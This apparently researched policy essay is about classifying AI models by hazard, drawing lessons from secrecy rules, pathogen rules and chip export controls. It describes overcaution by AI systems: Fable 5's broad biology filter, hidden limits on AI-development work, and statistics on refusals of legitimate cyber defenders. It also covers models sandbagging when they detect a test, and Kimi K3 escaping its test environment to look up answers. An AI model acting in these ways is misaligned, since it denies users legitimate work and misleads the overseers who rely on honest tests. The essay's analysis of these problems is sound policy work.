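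People can also appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. According to Unredacted (2017), this panel reviewed more than 2,400 documents between 1996 and the 2015 financial year. It released more information from over 1,800 of them (about 75%) and declassified 694 completely (about 29%). But people tend to appeal when they expect to win, and some of the documents may have been rightly classified at first. The figures therefore show that agencies often keep information secret for too long, but they don't measure how much of all government secrecy is unjustified.

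A 2010 law required inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to review how their agencies classify information. At the Defense Department, the inspector general found discrepancies in 70% of the documents reviewed. At the office that runs American spy satellites, 114 of 134 documents contained errors, as FAS reports. Many of the Defense Department's discrepancies were procedural, such as incorrect markings. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* explains that the inspectors had no generally accepted definition of over-classification and so mostly checked procedure, which doesn't show whether a document should be secret.

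### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a man in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier, and no law prohibited it. Congress responded by requiring a list of *select agents*, dangerous microbes and toxins that only registered laboratories could send or receive. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to cover possession and added security checks on staff.

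Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, describes an attempt by Dias and colleagues to measure how these laws affected research. They counted papers per million dollars of funding for two listed organisms and for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium used as a control.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
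| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Research on the unlisted bacterium also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole fall. The cost of a paper rose about 5.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for the unlisted bacterium, a roughly 3.7-fold difference. For Ebola, the difference was only about 1.5-fold. Morse, who helped lead the committee behind the original rules, gives other possible causes. Researchers may have moved to more expensive work, such as animal studies at BSL-3 and BSL-4, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding and the total number of papers also rose after 2001, and the extra money may have produced fewer papers per dollar.

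The rules clearly placed some burden on researchers. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. But in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated, so most seem to have objected only to the details of the rules.

The 2005 rules applied the same controls to every listed agent, although some were far more dangerous than others. After advisers recommended shortening or dividing the list, a 2010 executive order created a top tier, and a federal panel chose 13 agents for it. The new, stricter security applied only to those 13, but the change didn't by itself relax the existing rules for the others.

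### Satellites

In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for weapons. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory estimated the damage from a survey with 202 respondents. Companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of licensing problems, about 1% of the American space industry's revenue. The study also found that the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. By another count, in The Space Review, the share fell from 83% to 50%.

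Some European companies advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, and American officials often blamed the rules for creating these competitors. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, thinks the officials overstated the rules' effect. The American share reached 69% in 2013, while the strict rules still applied. The dot-com crash and the 2001 recession also hit American satellite companies just after the rules changed. The timing fits the officials' explanation poorly too, since the industry counts revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the order, and the first ITAR-free satellite didn't launch until April 2005.

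Hoffner's case against the market-share argument is convincing. The estimate of lost sales is better evidence of harm because companies tied those losses to specific licensing problems. However, the companies had an interest in looser rules.

### Blocked biologists and security staff

AI developers already choose the higher class when in doubt, as Anthropic did when it first activated ASL-3. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, though it said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, which the company calls necessary but not sufficient for High, but it completed none of its ten runs of the simulated network attack described earlier. Its class may therefore have been too high, although ten runs are too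 few to be sure, and High also covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

OpenAI also builds some caution into its measurements. When it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold for biology, it counts refusals as correct answers, so that a model can't look harmless by declining to answer. On one test, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a limited answer to 30% of the questions. If it could have answered only half of those correctly, this method would have overstated its score by 15 percentage points.

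Anthropic was much more cautious with Fable 5, its June 2026 model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explains that it deliberately launched the model with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, so Anthropic now seems to think that about that share of the questions it originally diverted were safe enough for Fable 5 to answer.

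Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. That is a good argument for a broad filter at launch, provided the company then narrows it, as Anthropic did within two months. But Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, where ordinary research most resembles dangerous work, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using it for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic also charges for some requests that the biology filter blocks, which may include a virologist's harmless ones.

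The pressure to look careful is clearest in Anthropic's response to the jailbreak that led to June's shutdown. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming more often. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack, so the classifier withheld almost nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic could hardly have left the jailbreak unfixed while it was trying to get the government to lift its restrictions.

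Fable 5 also limited some work on developing AI models, at first without notice to the user. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these limits visible. Hidden limits are especially harmful because users can't report a mistaken limit if they don't know it was applied.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refuse people who are defending computer systems. It used 2,390 requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of them overall, with individual rates from 6.6% to 19.5%. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. Not all of these refusals come from high hazard classes, since developers train most models to refuse some requests anyway. But defenders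 have to use the same words as attackers, so stricter filters will probably block more legitimate requests.

### Graded access

SecureBio, whose tests of biological refusals are described earlier, wants developers to separate three kinds of question. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse for all general users. Another 149 cover research with both good and bad uses, which verified scientists should be able to discuss. The remaining 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them.

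OpenAI and Anthropic already relax restrictions for some vetted users. OpenAI says that defenders approved under its Trusted Access for Cyber program get fewer refusals from its classifiers. But its biology program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A drug company can probably arrange this easily, but a student or a small laboratory in a poor country may be unable to.

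Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated intent. They weigh how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm it could do, how complex it is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. This would help people who can't get an institution to vouch for them. For the most dangerous requests, a developer should probably check both the content and user.

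### Would a licence for weights restrict speech?

If developers need a licence to publish the weights of a model in a high class, the requirement may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards.

Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which programmers also use to express ideas to each other. The reply, in a Lawfare essay, is that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to full protection as speech. Rozenshtein seems closer to right about the file itself, since people don't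 read weights to learn the author's opinion. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can check and extend their work, and a court might protect publication for that purpose.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections even while the question remains open. This is prudent, especially if Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is right that Supreme Court rulings leave little room to regulate open-weight models.

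The most likely template for those protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and to prove their case there. That court then had to rule promptly. Other decisions require licensing officials to follow narrow and definite standards. These rules make sense for weights too. Without a deadline, an agency can block a release by never answering, and a four-month wait may make a model nearly worthless when rivals improve that quickly. Vague standards also let an agency approve its friends' models and refuse those of its critics.

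These protections matter mainly for publication. A rule that a developer must lock up its unpublished weights doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

Security officials can reply that nobody can recall published weights. If the government discovers a serious danger the night before a release, it can't wait for a hearing. Explaining the decision in public might also tell attackers which flaws the model can exploit.

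Both points are right, but neither requires an open-ended ban or a secret standard. The government could block a release at once for, say, 14 days, and then have to persuade a judge to extend the block. The judge could examine classified evidence in private. If the alarm was false, the developer would lose two weeks. The standard could be public while the test tasks stayed secret, as proposed earlier for the NSA's benchmark.

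If the agency misses its deadline, it would be better to let a judge grant one short extension than to approve or refuse the model automatically. The agency would have to explain which test it still has to finish. Automatic approval could release a dangerous model because an office was short of staff, and automatic refusal would reward delay.

### Appeals, reasons, sunset dates and audits

The panel that hears secrecy appeals has released a lot of information, but far too slowly for an AI scheme to copy. LLRX's *Unlocking History* counts 400 cases in which the panel was still waiting for material from an agency. The oldest dated from 2011, and 290 were from before 2018. The article recommends that agencies treat the panel's decisions as precedents, so that people don't have to win the same argument repeatedly. An AI scheme should treat appeal decisions this way from the start. It should also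 let users appeal, because a large developer may be happy with a high class that keeps out smaller competitors.

Written reasons take little effort and make appeals much more useful. A regulator should state its estimate of p and the ratio of Cu to Co that it used. If it says a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a needless restriction, critics can challenge either number, which they couldn't do if it said only that it took a precautionary approach.

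A *sunset date*, on which a restriction ends unless someone renews it, may not be an easy way to correct old mistakes. ISOO, the office that oversees American secrecy, has recommended ending the current system of automatic declassification because the system can't keep up with the millions of existing records. The expiry dates proposed earlier for AI classes could have the same problem, because a harmless model would stay restricted for years if an overworked regulator never finished the new test. When a model has a high class only because nobody could rule out a danger, the regulator should have to pay for the new test and finish it by the expiry date.

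Error audits should work better for models than for secrets. FAS's *Inspector General Classification Reviews Due in September* points out that if correct classification is a matter of judgement, so is over-classification. A model's hacking class would instead be based on a test result at a stated budget, which an auditor could check by repeating the test with more effort. Suppose a regulator claims that each model in a class has at least a 5% chance of being dangerous, and an auditor finds no danger in a hundred of them. If the claim were true and the models' dangers were independent, this would happen less than 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006), so the regulator should lower its estimates.

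The auditor should also sample the low classes, since officials who hear only about false alarms may become too lenient. Filters are easier to audit than weights. An auditor could run the 144 harmless biology prompts and the competition requests through every major service each month and publish the share each refused.

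## How could a classification be gamed?

A developer games a classification when it lowers a model's class without lowering the model's hazard, for example by choosing an easy test. Getting a lower class by removing the model's ability to design viruses is not gaming, because the model has become less hazardous.

Developers have the most opportunity to game a classification, because they train the model and usually run the tests. Someone who retrains a model can conceal which model it came from. A model may also score below its ability even if its developer wants an honest result.

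### Chips built to fit the limits

American export controls on AI chips show how a company can design a product to stay under a published limit. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with connections to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the connections on Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly that speed. Nvidia made the A800 for China, which was almost the same chip with connections that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. It then reduced the connection speed of its newer H100 in a similar way and sold the result as the H800.

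The sales were legal, and the chips were a little worse. Slower connections matter when thousands of chips train one model, because the chips constantly exchange results. But the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* calls the H800 only a slightly modified H100, and says it was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. The lower connection speed evidently didn't stop a skilled buyer like the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and a later export chip, the H20.

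BIS redrew the limits in October 2023. It stopped considering connection speed, as National Law Review reports, and restricted any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more (an H100 has nearly 16,000). A second limit covered chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a *performance density* (performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's alert, explains that this limit was meant to stop people combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

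Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres has a performance of 4,800, which makes its density 6. If the maker splits the design into three chips, each has a performance of 1,600 and a third of the area, so the density is still 6 and the second limit applies to all three. Four chips of 1,200 would fall outside that limit, but the buyer would have to connect more of them to do the same work.

Nvidia responded again. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes each round:

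| Date | The government's move | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100 and H100 | The A800 and H800, with connections cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | The H20, with fewer processing cores but very fast memory |
| Spring 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Plans for the B30, with a type of memory that the controls didn't cover |

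The H20 was weak on what the 2023 limits measured, but it had fast memory, which they didn't measure. Fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model. It also helps with reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce enormous numbers of attempts.

Companies can also avoid restrictions by moving business to a company that isn't listed. Huawei, which faced American restrictions, sold its Honor business in 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security didn't list Honor, so Honor could work with American suppliers again. A class assigned to a file of weights is harder to avoid this way, because a new owner doesn't change the file.

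The government itself later relaxed the limits that Nvidia had spent years designing chips to fit under. In August 2025 it approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of the H200 to China case by case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so it is at more than three times the 4,800 limit.

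### Could developers do the same with AI models?

A limit on training compute would be easy to get around. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a developer can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and lose almost no capability, since capability grows gradually with compute. It can also shift compute into training other models, by distilling a larger model or merging two smaller ones.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below 10²⁶ operations is weak evidence of gaming. More efficient training would have had the same effect, and Anthropic has recommended a limit ten times lower, which a company deliberately staying below 10²⁶ would be unlikely to do.

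Benchmark limits are even easier to game. Nvidia had to sell a chip that was actually slower in some way, but a developer could train its model to fail one set of test questions and still be able to answer similar ones, much as it could distort a perplexity score.

### When developers grade themselves

A developer that tests its own model chooses the test, the level of effort and how to report the result. When it advertises the model, it makes these choices to get a high score. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) examines how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared its October model with rivals. Moonshot ran the model at maximum reasoning effort, mostly with software made by Anthropic. It took some of the rivals' scores from their own publications and measured others itself. It chose the pass mark on one test, and on another it gave zero to rivals' runs that had looked up the answers online.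 Maier considers the figures Moonshot's best presentation of its model, but doesn't think they are wrong.

A developer that wanted a low hazard class could test for dangerous capabilities with less effort and a stricter pass mark than it uses for the scores it advertises. A regulator could therefore compare the company's claims to customers with its safety reports. If the advertised coding score came from 50 attempts and the hacking score from one, the company should have to explain the difference.

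A company could also game a classification through the wording of its own rules. After OpenAI cautiously graded GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that the grade required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so skipping the safeguards could have been illegal.

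OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework was "ambiguous", and that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed that the model lacked it. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

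Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

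OpenAI's reading has some merit, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to cause a disaster by itself. Its handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It took the lack of definitive evidence about hacking as a reason for caution, but accepted indirect tests of autonomy as enough to leave safeguards out. It also published its interpretation in the safety report for the model it was releasing, when it had an obvious interest in the answer.

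The dispute in this case was about handling requirements, not the class, so a regulator who checked only the class would have found nothing wrong. A company can weaken handling requirements through how it interprets them while its model stays in a high class.

In July 2026 the argument turned to which class a model belonged in. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin as saying it looked "awfully like" a model OpenAI was using internally had met the criteria for Critical, the highest level. In August OpenAI said that no model before Astra had exceeded High. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, because OpenAI writes the threshold, holds most of the evidence and decides whether a model meets the threshold.

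### Models that behave differently under test

An AI model can behave differently when something in the prompt or setting suggests a test, whereas acetone catches fire at the same temperature whether or not anyone is measuring it. The model may act more cautiously than usual or deliberately score below its ability.

This is hard to establish from scores alone. Noise, for example, could also explain Claude Opus 4.6's slightly lower result in Anthropic's biology trials.

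The effect on a hazard class could be large. Suppose a model can complete a certain attack in 40% of attempts, but in 80% of test runs it detects the test and fails. Its measured success rate will be about 8% (0.2 × 40%). More runs won't correct this. After 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 6% to 10%, far below the true 40%.

A low class is valid only if the model did its best in testing, and a model that recognizes a test may not. A high class is more reliable because a model that breaks into a network has demonstrated the ability, though testers must still check that it didn't find the answers somewhere. A certificate for a low class should state how the testers checked whether the model recognized that it was being tested, and what they found. If they found strong signs that it did, "not tested" would be more accurate than a low class.

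Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. An auditor could likewise compare an AI model's test results with its performance in ordinary use. If a model regularly finds serious flaws in customers' software but misses similar flaws in a hacking test, the test probably understates its ability.

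### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the October model that Maier examined, is an open-weight model whose developer, Moonshot, made a real attempt to reduce its hazard. Moonshot built it from Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across what Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls "hundreds of downstream domains". The model became better at hacking as this training grew, although Maier says nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public version, it removed both but kept general programming tasks.

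Moonshot then compared versions on an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
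|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points).

Extra attempts could make up much of the difference. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a score of 81% in three attempts would mean a 42.5% chance of success on each attempt. Four attempts would then solve about 89% of the tasks, and five about 94%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so more attempts would help less than this, but an attacker who can keep trying all night would still lose little capability.

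Moonshot doesn't claim to have made the model harmless. It says it didn't want open weights to extend what the best models can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. These are reasonable arguments for releasing the model, but a score of 81% is no reason to put it in a low hazard class. If a scheme had a boundary at 85%, the removal would have lowered the model's class while leaving it far more capable than Kimi K3.

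### Removal or concealment?

A developer can lower a test score by keeping dangerous material out of training, or by training a finished model to refuse or appear ignorant. Both methods may produce the same score, but a tester can retrain the model a little on the missing subject and see how quickly the ability returns.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training text for language models with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens of text, while safeguards added after training have generally struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

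Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that ten thousand steps of such retraining cost only about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. They also ran their own experiment on models of up to 3 billion weights that learn patterns in proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the largest model worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and hardly affected its results on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored its performance for at most about $80.

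That repair took up to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than half a percent of the original training compute, which the usual rule of thumb puts at about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations. The compute needed for the repair rose with model size, which gives some hope that the ability would be harder to restore in larger models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion weights. Training all of them on 300 million tokens would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly $7,000 at the prices assumed earlier. This is a rough upper estimate for that amount of text, and the true figure could be much lower because the model uses only some of its weights for each token. However, hacking skills may need far more training than biological facts do, and few people can set up a run for a model this large. Moonshot, or anyone with the published weights and enough chips, could find out how much training is needed by retraining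 the model on security tasks and repeating the test.

The class should depend on the result of that experiment. If $7,000 restores the ability, a test with a $100,000 elicitation budget should give the filtered model the same class as the unfiltered one, even though Moonshot removed the material honestly. If restoring it costs $10 million, the lower class is justified. Regulators could require scores with and without the removal, as Moonshot published, and a third score after retraining.

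### Countermeasures and their costs

**Held-back tests** keep their questions secret so that developers can't train for them, though someone has to keep writing new questions, as with the NSA's benchmark. They can also stop a model from looking up the answers, as Kimi K3 did in August after escaping the closed environment where it was being tested. A tester can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but questions for a closed model normally pass through the developer's servers, so the developer may have a copy after one use. Secret questions also don't help much if the model can tell that it is being tested.

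**Independent graders** prevent the developer from choosing the test and how much effort goes into it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* quotes the agencies' conclusion that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. That conclusion is much more useful to a regulator than a score on the developer's own test.

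Outside testing of a closed model before release requires the developer to share access, which creates another place from which someone could steal the weights. It also takes time and scarce experts. The regulator should choose the grader, because a developer would have a reason to pick a lenient one. Testing alone couldn't have resolved the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI and its critics disagreed about how to interpret the framework. To resolve that kind of dispute, a regulator would have to publish binding interpretations before a release.

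Using **several criteria at once** makes a classification harder to game only if a model can't escape by staying below the threshold on just one of them. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips with both fast arithmetic and fast connections, so Nvidia could escape it by slowing the connections. Under the 2023 rule, a chip was covered if it exceeded either of two main limits. This approach produces more false alarms. If each of five independent tests wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, about 23% of harmless models will be flagged by at least one test (1 − 0.95⁵).

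To limit the equivalent problem for chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) exempts chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. The exemption spares ordinary graphics cards, but it makes the classification depend partly on a company's marketing.

The same rule includes a better approach for products close to the line. Exporters could send some less powerful chips to China without a full licence if they notified BIS first and gave it 25 days to object. An AI scheme could have a similar band below each class boundary, where developers would only have to report the model and share their test results. Officials would then see whether many models fell just below the line. The drawback would be paperwork and a few weeks' delay.

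**Audits after release** can find what earlier tests missed, including abilities that appear only in ordinary use. Repeating the network attack would cost about $14,500 per model, plus staff. A company that hosts its model can restrict the service after a bad result. If the weights are open, a bad result can only lead to a corrected class and a warning to users.

**Penalties** have to outweigh the gain from cheating. If releasing a model early is worth $100 million and regulators catch one cheat in five, the fine must exceed $500 million. Penalties under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars, which is small by comparison. Export-control penalties can be larger. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, paid about $213 million to settle charges over sales to a Chinese military university. But the settlement came in 2025, ten years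 after the sales began, and an AI model would be obsolete long before a penalty that slow arrived.

Heavy fines also give developers a reason to write vague rules and avoid tests that might go badly. It would be better to reserve the largest fines for false statements and hidden results, and to treat an honest test that turned out wrong as a reason to reclassify the model. Fines can't stop a company from designing a model to fall just under the limit, because that is legal. Only a better criterion can, and the seven months of H800 sales show why a bad one should be replaced quickly.
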